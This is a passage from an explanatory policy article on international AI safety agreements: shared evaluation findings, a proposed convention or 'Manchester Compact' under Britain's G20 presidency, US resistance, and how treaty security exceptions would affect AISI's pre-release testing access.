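Other parts of the declaration could still help governments with little testing capacity. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools and results. They also plan systems to warn quickly of serious incidents. A country without early access to a model would at least learn sooner what others had found.

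### A convention under Britain's G20 presidency

British politicians have made two proposals for a wider agreement in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four principles, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

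A convention would normally bind the countries that ratify it, while a compact might be a statement of shared aims, like the Paris Call. So far, neither proposal has a published clause on access to unreleased models.

American support is the main uncertainty. In September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs support from both the United States and China.

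If the United States ratified a convention, the treaty's value to outside testers would depend mostly on its exceptions. Treaties on trade and technology usually let a country put its own security first. The White House gave security as its reason in September, so a convention with a broad security exception would have allowed the request.

A better clause would let the host state's institute and accredited foreign institutes start testing on the same day. The White House could still have delayed the model's release to companies while it secured American systems, but it would have had no reason to delay AISI's testing. Washington might accept this more readily than a ban on security reviews, because it would lose only the right to test first.
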